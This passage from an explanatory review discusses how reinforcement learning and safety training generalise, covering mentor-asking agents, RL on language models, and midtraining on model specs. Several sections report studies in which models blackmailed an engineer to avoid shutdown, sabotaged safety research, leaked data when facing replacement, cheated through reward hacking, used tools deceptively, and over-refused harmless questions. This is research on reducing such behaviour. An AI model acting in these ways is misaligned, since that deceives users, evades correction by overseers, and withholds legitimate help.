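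In the same paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states, no resets and irreversible mistakes. They measure reward regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and the mentor's from the same starting point, so it includes the reward an agent loses by getting permanently stuck somewhere worse than the mentor. They prove that any algorithm with the general guarantee against catastrophe has a reward regret of at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret, where T is the number of steps. The average loss of reward per step therefore goes to zero as the catastrophe regret does. Roughly, the result holds because "catastrophe" in the earlier model can stand for any irreversible move into a worse position than the mentor's.

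Asking a mentor for help solves the Heaven or Hell problem if the mentor already knows which way leads to Heaven. This gives little support to the idea that reward alone is enough, because the algorithm doesn't use the rewards the agent receives. For the same reason, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will perform nearly as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre advisor.

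### What the guarantee costs

The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows this bound as a share of all steps, leaving out constants.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, run of a million steps | Share of steps with a question, run of a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
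| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

These are upper limits, so a real agent might need fewer questions. But the number of small regions needed to cover a space multiplies with each added dimension, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions unless the agent can compress it. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space one question at a time.

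An agent that asks a mentor for help needs one whose choices are almost always safe. Where no such person exists, it may be better not to use AI for the job. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. A surgical robot can often hold still while a surgeon looks at the screen, but a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres if it waits two seconds for an answer. And if the danger is as new to the mentor as to the agent, the mentor can only guess too.

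The theorems also require the agent to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has one.

### Does the agent notice what is new?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested an agent that could ask for help in CoinRun, the game in which Kenton and colleagues had used disagreement within an ensemble as a warning. The agent learned by RL from scratch on levels with the coin at the far right, then played 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. A second agent, trained on the new kind of level, acted as its mentor. The first agent asked for help when it was unsure, for example when even its most likely action had a low probability.

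Asking for help improved results with all five measures of uncertainty, but the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall on the right, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. Asking at random moments worked better than using any of the five measures. A program that looked for anomalies in the agent's internal representation of the scene did about as well as random asking.

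To find out why, the researchers trained two controllers on the new levels to decide when to ask. The controller that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The controller that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Apparently the agent's network did not represent the coin, because the agent had never needed to recognise it to earn its reward.

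A weakness that is harmless when an agent misses a coin could be fatal when it meets a hazard. If an agent never had a reason in training to tell acid from water, it may treat a pool of acid as familiar and so not ask for help, even if it is willing to ask when unsure. One experiment with one game can't establish how common this problem is, and agents with richer training may represent much more of what they see.

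Results across more environments are not much better. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help in 19 simulated environments, from grid mazes to robot arms, and penalised the agent for every step on which an expert took control. No method came first in more than three environments. In several, asking at random, at a rate chosen beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods. In ten, a controller trained on the test conditions did much better than any realistic method, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

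Asking for help at random can work well when the score depends on a whole episode, since some of the questions will come early enough to help. It works badly when a single wrong action is fatal, as it is near a cliff, because an agent that asks on a random half of its steps has a 50% chance of not asking when it most needs help.

Danesh and colleagues' most useful idea was to simulate working with an expert, which their agents had never done during training. They trained a weaker version of each agent on fewer tasks, had the original agent act as its expert, and used the pair to choose the rule for when to ask for help. Methods tuned this way did better than the others in 14 of the 19 environments. This kind of simulation can prepare an agent for situations it can't handle alone, but only by using tasks that its designers already have.

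### Can reward teach an agent to ask?

An agent can also use RL to learn when to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the training data came from 134 simulated trips through tunnels, in which human operators gave the robot a new waypoint when it stopped making progress. A robot stuck behind a rock can wait for an answer, so an agent learns less from such data about dangers that leave no time to wait.

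*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) applies RL to a pretrained model that controls a simulated household robot. The robot has to fetch a particular object and can ask the user which one they mean. In unfamiliar homes and on unfamiliar tasks, it did significantly better than a version trained without the ability to ask, which did little better than picking a candidate object at random.

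Without special training, language models have often been poor at recognising when they need help and asking for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of early 2026 on 300 programming and database tasks. Each task lacked three to five pieces of information. For example, one asked for a count of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without saying how quick. With the missing information supplied, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks, and none solved more than 10% of the programming tasks. The models often made confident guesses about the missing information, and some asked many vague questions.

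Newer models may well do better, so the more lasting result is that RL helped. The researchers rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and finding the gaps, and it improved at asking and at the tasks. The gains carried over from one type of task to the other. That is encouraging, because a model can practise asking where a wrong guess does no harm. But these gaps were facts missing from a request, and training on human text already equips a model to recognise that a word like "quick" needs a number. Recognising an unfamiliar physical danger may take knowledge that the model lacks.

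The mentor can also be a language model. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) combined a trained RL agent with a small language model in FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The program ran the agent's network several times with random parts switched off, and consulted the language model if the results varied too much. Consulting the language model made no difference on the kind of map the agent had trained on, but on transfer tasks the combined system earned a reward of 0.95 out of 1. A language model is always available as a mentor, but its information about dangers such as thin ice comes from text that people wrote.

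## How does reinforcement learning generalise in models already trained on human text?

A language model can act as the agent itself as well as advise another agent. Because its training text already described dangers such as thin ice and lava, RL only has to get the model to use that knowledge, which is much easier than teaching it about danger from scratch.

### What pretraining supplies

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of human writing. Suppose a leaflet contains the sentence "Stopping this sedative suddenly can cause seizures." If the model gives "seizures" a low probability after the first six words, training adjusts its weights to raise that probability. After many such texts, the weights link sudden withdrawal with seizures, and seizures with emergencies. The model thus learns what sudden withdrawal can cause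 and how serious it is, without harming anyone.

A model can have this information without using it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. The user will be home alone, doesn't want a doctor and asks only for some calming films. One model listed films. Another, trained from the same starting point with different rewards, warned about seizures and told the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist how to reduce the dose safely. The first model had almost certainly learned about withdrawal too, so the difference in rewards probably affected how the models used this information rather than whether they had it.

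Pretraining also makes it harder to say which dangers are new. A danger missing from the RL stage may appear in thousands of pretraining documents, in which case it isn't a new kind of hazard for that model. Text covers only the dangers that somebody has discovered and written about, though the model may be able to work out others from those. For example, it may well treat a new sedative with caution because the drug resembles older ones. A hazard that resembles nothing in the text would still be new to the model.

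### How RL works on a language model

The policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next token. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the reward usually comes only when the response is complete. A popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

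Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

A computer can check a mathematical answer or run a program, but no such check exists for safety. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They can also write down what a good response to each prompt should contain and score responses against that. This is RL alone only in the looser sense, because the reward already includes people's judgement of danger. The training is also fairly safe, because nobody acts on the advice about sedatives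 that the model gives during practice.

Many versions also penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, give the best policy under such a penalty:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000. If only one response earns the reward, its probability rises from one in a thousand to about 96%, or from one in a million to only about 2%. A response that starts with zero probability never appears. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting model, and researchers disagree about how far RL can take a model beyond it.

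### New rules and new cities

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Both methods used the same amount of computation and started from the same model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama that could process images and had already been through some SFT.

In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "north" but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. In other tests, the researchers kept the rules the same and changed what the model saw, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

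| What changed in the test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Way of giving directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Way of giving directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

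The two rows on giving directions show the share of correct steps, and the others show the share of tasks completed. Every score rose with RL and fell with SFT. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept answering with compass directions, which the test no longer accepted.

The new rule was always in the prompt, so the model did not have to discover it. This makes the result more relevant to danger, because a model that can apply an unfamiliar written rule can also obey a warning about a hazard absent from its RL training. RL preserved this ability, which narrow SFT damaged. But the gains on the card game were small, and the model still failed 85% of the time with the new values.

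RL also depended on the earlier SFT. Without it, the model gave such long and rambling answers that the program could not find an answer to reward, and every run failed. But RL could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT. RL helped more when the model could try again after a checking program identified its errors. Performance on the new card values rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, compared with half a point with a single round.

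The claim that RL generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is too general. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap by filtering the training examples, which suggests that the data is partly responsible. It also cites work in which small models reasoned better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after RL.

### Old abilities, used more often

A model that does better on new problems after RL may have learned something new or may be using an old ability more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

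Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. It has a 92% chance of solving each problem at least once in 256 attempts, so its pass@256 is 92%. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 1% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The models trained with RL did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least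 once in 256 attempts, steadily fell. Lucky guesses alone don't explain the original models' correct answers. The researchers read the reasoning behind those answers for 25 of the hardest problems in another test and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

They also tested a model trained by distillation, a form of SFT in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. It solved more problems than its original model, however many attempts both had. SFT did worse in the card game but better here, presumably because the stronger model's solutions contained reasoning that the weaker model lacked.

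*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) reports experiments that give some support to both sides. The models had to carry out new combinations of familiar instructions, such as "jump twice and turn left" after practising jumping twice and turning left separately. On commands longer than any in training, a Llama model got 12% right after SFT and 23% after RL with the better of two rewards. The SFT models tended to reuse combinations they had seen often. But RL mainly raised accuracy on the first answer, and the two methods did about equally well when the models had many attempts.

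If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, that is disappointing for discovery but much less so for safety, because an agent facing a cliff gets one attempt. A model that mentions seizures in one response out of 256 protects hardly anyone. RL that raised this to 255 would be extremely valuable even if it taught the model no medicine, but it would not protect the model from a danger that neither its pretraining nor its own attempts had revealed.

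### When every attempt fails

The advantage formula explains part of the pattern. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward is 0, so the average reward and every advantage are also 0. The model then learns nothing from the problem, though it most needs to learn from problems like this.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this observation to answer Yue and colleagues. They gave a model up to 256 attempts at each problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They then did a little SFT on a teacher's written solutions to 20 of these problems, followed by ordinary RL. They ran this cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 ended 9.8 points higher than before training, whereas ordinary RL alone lowered it by half a point.

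So RL can be part of a process that takes a model well beyond its original abilities, though the new reasoning came from the teacher and RL made it dependable. Cai and colleagues also mention studies in which longer and more carefully controlled RL extended what a model could do. Yue and colleagues left that possibility open, and they tested only fairly small open models, so their result shouldn't count as a fixed limit on RL.

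The same arithmetic applies to rare dangerous behavior. Suppose a model gives a deadly answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts. Only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain that answer, and training can't penalize it in the others. The answer may still become rarer if training on other prompts makes the model more careful in general. Whether safety training generalizes in this way therefore matters more than how well it works on the training prompts.

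### Two studies of safety training

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports that RL makes reasoning models safer than SFT does. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can go wrong. One such model scored 0.35 out of 1 on harmful questions about deception, while an ordinary chat model of the same size and design scored 0.91.

The effect of SFT depended heavily on the examples. The best of three sets raised one model's average safety score on a test called AttaQ from 0.37 to 0.76, but another set lowered a second model's score from 0.73 to 0.49. RL, using the same prompts as the best set, raised the two models' scores to 0.78 and 0.81. On a second test, AIR-Bench, the models scored 0.66 and 0.58 after RL, compared with 0.59 and 0.51 after the best SFT. RL did not harm their mathematics scores. Its safety gains over good SFT were modest, and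 the larger benefit was that nobody had to write or select good example responses.

Haldar and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They distinguish on-policy training, where the model learns from its own fresh responses, from off-policy training, which uses a fixed collection of better and worse responses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the best off-policy method scored 66.1 out of 100 in total for safety and usefulness, while ordinary on-policy GRPO scored 38.2. GRPO scored only 16.8 with a smaller model.

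| | Jia and colleagues | Haldar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Reasoning models with earlier training after pretraining | Base models straight from pretraining |
| Source of the reward | Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model with top scores on a standard test | DeBERTa, an older and much smaller reward model |
| Compared with | SFT on example responses | Training on pairs of better and worse responses |
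| What the safety tests measured | Harmlessness of answers and how often the model refused | Resistance to attacks, telling harmful prompts from safe ones, and recognising hateful text |

The two studies differ in so many ways that they don't really conflict. The most important difference is probably the reward. Haldar and colleagues blame reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good. Their smaller model refused to say how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. Jia and colleagues also used a DeBERTa reward model, but only to grade the AttaQ answers after training. Even if a network judges ordinary answers well enough, a model can exploit its mistakes during RL, as the Road Runner agent exploited the mistakes of its Blocker.

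The starting model probably matters too. Chu and colleagues' RL runs failed when they began from a base model, which hasn't yet learned to answer questions in an orderly way. No experiment changed only the reward or only the starting model, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Each study's tests also have a weakness. AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Jia and colleagues' models still answered ordinary mathematics problems, but this doesn't show that they would answer a harmless question about a sensitive subject. Excessive refusal can't fully explain Haldar and colleagues' results, since one kind of attack still succeeded against the larger GRPO model 62% of the time. Their hybrid method, which mixed on-policy and off-policy training, scored 66.3. That is almost the same as the best off-policy method, so the model's own trial and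 error added very little.

### Rewarding good character

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested directly whether rewarding good behavior in some situations improves behavior in others. They listed 15 traits an AI system should have. Several involve handling danger, such as spotting hazards early and acting in reversible steps, keeping future options open, and accepting correction or shutdown. Others include truthfulness, fairness, openness about uncertainty, and protecting the weaker party in a dispute.

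A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each with criteria for a good response, in 12 fields including medicine, law, engineering and games. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 robots before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes. This requires a firmware update, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. A good response would be to look for a way to avoid the update, or to update only a few robots at their chargers, with a plan for reversing it and a clear statement of the remaining risk.

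These conversations made up 5% of the training data in an otherwise normal RL run. A baseline model had the same amount of training without them. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. Another 53 tests, built independently, were more important and covered deception, cheating on programming tasks and medical advice, among many other topics.

| Conversations used in training | Tests | Tests where the model beat the baseline | Average gain |
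|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 fields | All 53 independent tests | 44 | 9.1 points |
| All 12 fields | The 16 of these based on real use | 14 | 3.6 points |
| Health only | 19 tests unrelated to health | 17 | 11.3 points |

Of the 44 improvements, 30 were statistically significant, and 3 of the 53 tests showed a significant decline. In the most surprising result (last row), a model rewarded for good behavior only in conversations about health cheated less on impossible programming tasks, where its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on the health tests.

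The researchers also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model with the trait rewards improved on seven. This is strong evidence that the trait rewards caused the improvement, rather than exposure to the dilemmas in the conversations alone.

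Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. To measure the rest, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where neither model refused. The new model was still better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on average. But seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits themselves, and the gain averaged 0.20 on these and about 0.06 on the other 13. On a test of scheming (secretly working against the people in charge), the gain was only 0.002.

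The changes also partly withstood harmful prompts and training. When a prompt told the models to play a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and the new model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. The new model also resisted later training on bad medical advice better than a model that had not yet been through RL. That comparison can't show whether the trait rewards were responsible, because any long run of RL might have had the same effect.

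This is a very good result for ordinary advice, given the small change in the training data, but it is much weaker as protection against a catastrophe. On a test of deceptive tool use, the rate of misbehavior fell from 91% to 68%, a real improvement that still left the model misbehaving most of the time. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests may be less independent than they look, because honesty helps in both medical conversations and programming tasks. They see this overlap as the main idea of the paper, but it means that they tested familiar virtues in new settings, and the model may have read about every danger involved.

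### When cheating spreads

Rewards can also spread bad behavior. Jagadeesh and colleagues based their idea partly on earlier findings that a model trained to write insecure code may start deceiving people and giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. They also describe *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which found something similar with RL.

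MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model factual documents about ways to cheat on tasks. They then trained it with RL on tasks where some of this cheating would earn the reward, and it reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that the tasks had not rewarded, including attempts to sabotage safety research. As with the sedative, the information came from text and the reward determined whether the model used it, but here the reward favored misusing it.

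The Persona Selection Model, a theory that Jagadeesh and colleagues draw on, offers one explanation for why both good and bad behavior can spread beyond the tasks used in training. According to this theory, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects and refines one of them. Human writing contains careful doctors and habitual cheats, and someone who cheats in one place often cheats elsewhere. Rewarding a model for cheating might therefore strengthen the whole character of a cheat, while rewarding honest medical advice might strengthen a different character. Other researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to harmful characters, and strengthening these patterns made misbehavior more common on many kinds of task. This supports the theory but doesn't show that it explains every case of wide transfer.

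MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced the spread with a method related to inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model to misbehave. A model trained this way is less likely to misbehave once the instruction is removed. A plausible reason is that cheating on request is much weaker evidence of bad character than cheating without permission. If so, the wording of the prompt can change what the model learns from a reward, but only if the model already understands the words.

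Developers who use RL on a pretrained model can therefore get much more good or much more harm than they rewarded, and a flaw in the reward for one task may affect the model's behaviour in an unrelated task. None of these studies tests RL from scratch, where such wide transfer seems much less likely. The pretrained models had already learned from human writing to connect honest medical advice with honest programming, so rewards could strengthen that connection, but an agent that had learned only from its own falls into lava would not have it.

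## Does teaching rules and reasons work better than showing examples?

A model trained on rewards or example responses has to infer why one action is better than another. People can also state the rule or reason directly, either in the prompt, as with the new card values in Chu and colleagues' experiment, or in the training text.

Suppose someone tells a household robot never to touch the hob. The rule keeps it off the hob but doesn't cover the iron. If the robot also learns that anything hotter than 80°C will melt its fingers, it can avoid the iron, a candle and machines it has never seen, if it can tell they are hot. The reason covers more cases than the rule, but the robot can also use it to justify exceptions. When in a hurry, it might conclude that a very quick touch wouldn't melt its fingers.

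### Early methods

Researchers first gave written safety rules to agents in small simulated worlds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2021), agents moving around a grid received a one-sentence rule, such as one forbidding them to walk on water. One network turned the sentence into a map of forbidden cells, and another learned by RL to collect rewards while obeying the rule.

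In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a language model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. The model first learns from example responses whose reasoning refers to the policy. The prompt leaves the policy out, so the model has to remember it. The model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a grader that is given the policy. Because the method combines instruction, examples and reward, it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

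### Better answers to the same dilemmas

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tried to separate some of these effects. In 2025 they reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for training that would stop this behavior in Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

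In three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. Researchers then generated many dilemmas similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that didn't take the harmful option, but the rate fell only to 15%.

Next, they generated new responses to such dilemmas. This time they added instructions to the prompt, such as to be honest and respect human decisions, and removed them before training. The new responses discussed ethics more. In one, the model explained that changing performance data would falsify records, and that the right course was to object openly. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

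| What Claude Sonnet 4 learned from | Amount of text | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Responses that avoided the harmful option | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| New responses with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More responses of this kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

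This is a large improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The researchers generated the better set with different instructions rather than adding reasons to the old responses, so the two sets may have differed in other ways, such as how openly the model raised objections. A cleaner test would compare one set of responses with the same set minus its explanations.

The most surprising result is in the last row. In this training data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, someone who protects a power grid from hackers wants to let software take more drastic action without waiting for approval. The existing limit dates from an accident in which an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. The model recommends finding out why the accident happened, and letting the software act alone only where the action is easy to reverse and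 does little damage. It doesn't suggest a new numerical limit.

These conversations did not resemble the tests or require the model to act, but training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about test-like dilemmas. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. Training on test-like dilemmas can therefore hide misbehavior that still occurs in other situations.

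Giving advice was not enough by itself. A copy of Claude had produced the final version of each answer by rewriting a draft while consulting the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The improvement therefore depends heavily on the quality of the answers. Their careful reasoning is a plausible explanation for it, but not the only one.

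Even a 1% failure rate is high if a single failure would be a catastrophe, because the risk adds up over many dilemmas. A large percentage reduction in failures may therefore still not be enough. Real users rarely put a model in situations this extreme, however, so the rates in these tests do not predict how often accidents will happen.

### Learning from documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also taught Claude about its constitution through documents instead of conversations. They had a model write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, along with stories about AI systems that behaved well. They trained a base model on these documents as in pretraining, then on ordinary conversations so that it could act as an assistant. With a large and well-designed collection of documents, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

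The stories were not about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation. They let the writer show both what a character does and what it thinks while deciding. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model with too little safety training for some situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. If so, stories about well-behaved AI systems would change what it falls back on. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI system in the test had a name other than Claude.

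They found that documents also taught facts about the constitution better than conversations containing the same information. They think this is because a model learns most of its facts from documents, while conversations mainly teach it how an assistant talks. If an assistant in a training conversation states a fact that is new to the model, the model may learn that assistants make things up.

The improvement lasted through later RL. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had learned from the documents, and trained all four with RL on tasks about avoiding harm. The three continued to do better than the fourth, and they report that the documents and the RL strengthened each other.

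The researchers also changed the RL tasks. Most of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of simple conversations with a user, whereas in the tests the model acted through tools such as email. They took existing conversations about harmful requests, added descriptions of tools and made the opening instructions more varied. The tools were never useful and a human user was always present, but the model still improved somewhat faster on the three tests of harmful choices. The gain was small, but it came from RL, and it fits the results from CoinRun, where agents did better after training on levels in which the coin's position varied.

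### The cheese experiment

Example responses can fit more than one lesson, just as the CoinRun levels equally rewarded running right and getting the coin. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that a written explanation can determine which lesson a model learns from the same examples.

Midtraining is training on documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of behavior. A model spec, like Claude's constitution, is a written description of how a model should behave. Li and colleagues wrote two specs for an imaginary assistant that strongly prefers cheeses such as cream cheese to ones such as Brie. One spec attributes this to a general preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things.

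They then trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about one of the specs. Afterwards, they trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. When asked about other subjects, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The examples were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents.

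Both stages mattered. Copies of the model that trained on the documents and some general conversations, but not on the cheese preferences, applied their spec's values less consistently. The documents apparently gave the model a possible explanation of its behavior, and the examples then taught it to behave that way.

Teaching reasons could be useful for safety because examples of safe behavior often have several possible explanations. If a robot always walks around puddles, it might be avoiding water, reflections or anything on the floor. Teaching it that water can cause a short circuit makes the right explanation clear, and could also keep it away from a dripping pipe. But someone has to know the right explanation to write it down.

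### Safety results for midtraining

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem. The model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning examples were single answers in ordinary conversations, with no tools and no such temptation. The table shows how often two open models from Alibaba did harm.

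| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle method follows the first stage of deliberative alignment but leaves out the RL stage, so the table does not compare midtraining with OpenAI's full method. Midtraining's advantage was also much smaller for the newer model.

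The benefit of midtraining shrank further with more examples. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Midtraining always helped, and models that had it needed roughly 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result. But with the most examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining, as long as the examples included reasoning, and it almost never did harm on this test either way. Explanation therefore seems to help models learn more from each example, which matters most for rare dangers, because developers have few examples of them.

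The spec had also prepared the models for this particular temptation. It explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, why a good goal doesn't justify harmful means, and how Buddhist ideas about impermanence might help a model accept being replaced. The spec's writers had clearly thought about this danger, so in the terms used for lava, it was a known hazard in a new place.

### Reasons or more rules?

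Li and colleagues compared reasons with rules more directly. They expanded a spec of five rules in two ways. One version explained the values behind each rule, and the other divided each rule into many narrower ones. The two versions were equally long, and all the models trained on the same amount of text.

The version with more detailed rules and the version with explanations both reduced harmful behavior compared with the original five rules, so this experiment doesn't support the claim that rules are useless without reasons. The explanations had a clearer advantage against one kind of bad reasoning, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B reasoned this way in 20% of cases with the original five rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

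The result makes sense if models misuse a rule because its purpose is unclear. Suppose a company tells its email agent to "protect the company's interests". The agent could read this as permission to stop anyone from replacing it. That reading is much harder to defend if the agent is also told that the rule exists partly to protect the company from its own software. A specific rule against resisting replacement would also work, but only if someone had thought of that case.

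### Where midtraining had little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well in fictional situations, and another on the same number about systems behaving badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

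On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy with good examples did best and the one with bad examples did worst, as expected, though the differences were fairly small. In conversations, the two copies that had trained on documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. On tasks that involved using tools, all three averaged about the same. On one test of whether good behavior carries over to new situations, the copy with bad examples did better than the one with good examples.

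OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made the model focus more on safety, whether the systems in them behaved well or badly. That would explain why even bad examples helped in conversations. The researchers have no good explanation for why bad examples sometimes helped more than good ones.

OpenAI's documents included reasons for the systems' choices, so a lack of reasons can't be the whole explanation. But the later training contained no safety examples, to avoid confusing the results. This may account for much of the difference, because Li and colleagues found that midtraining worked much better when combined with examples of the intended behavior. However, Kutasov and colleagues got a large improvement by training on their documents and then only on generic conversations, so the missing examples may not explain everything. OpenAI's documents also described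 AI systems in general, while Anthropic's mostly described how Claude should behave. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time in the same model.

A team at Google DeepMind got intermediate results with Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. The researchers wrote a list of good traits, trained the model on documents about an assistant with those traits, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that showed them. They used four tests that differed considerably from the training conversations. In the first, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm a delusion. In the second, it had strong incentives to break a rule while using tools. In the third, another program pressed the model over five turns to abandon one of its traits. The fourth resembled Li and colleagues' email scenario.

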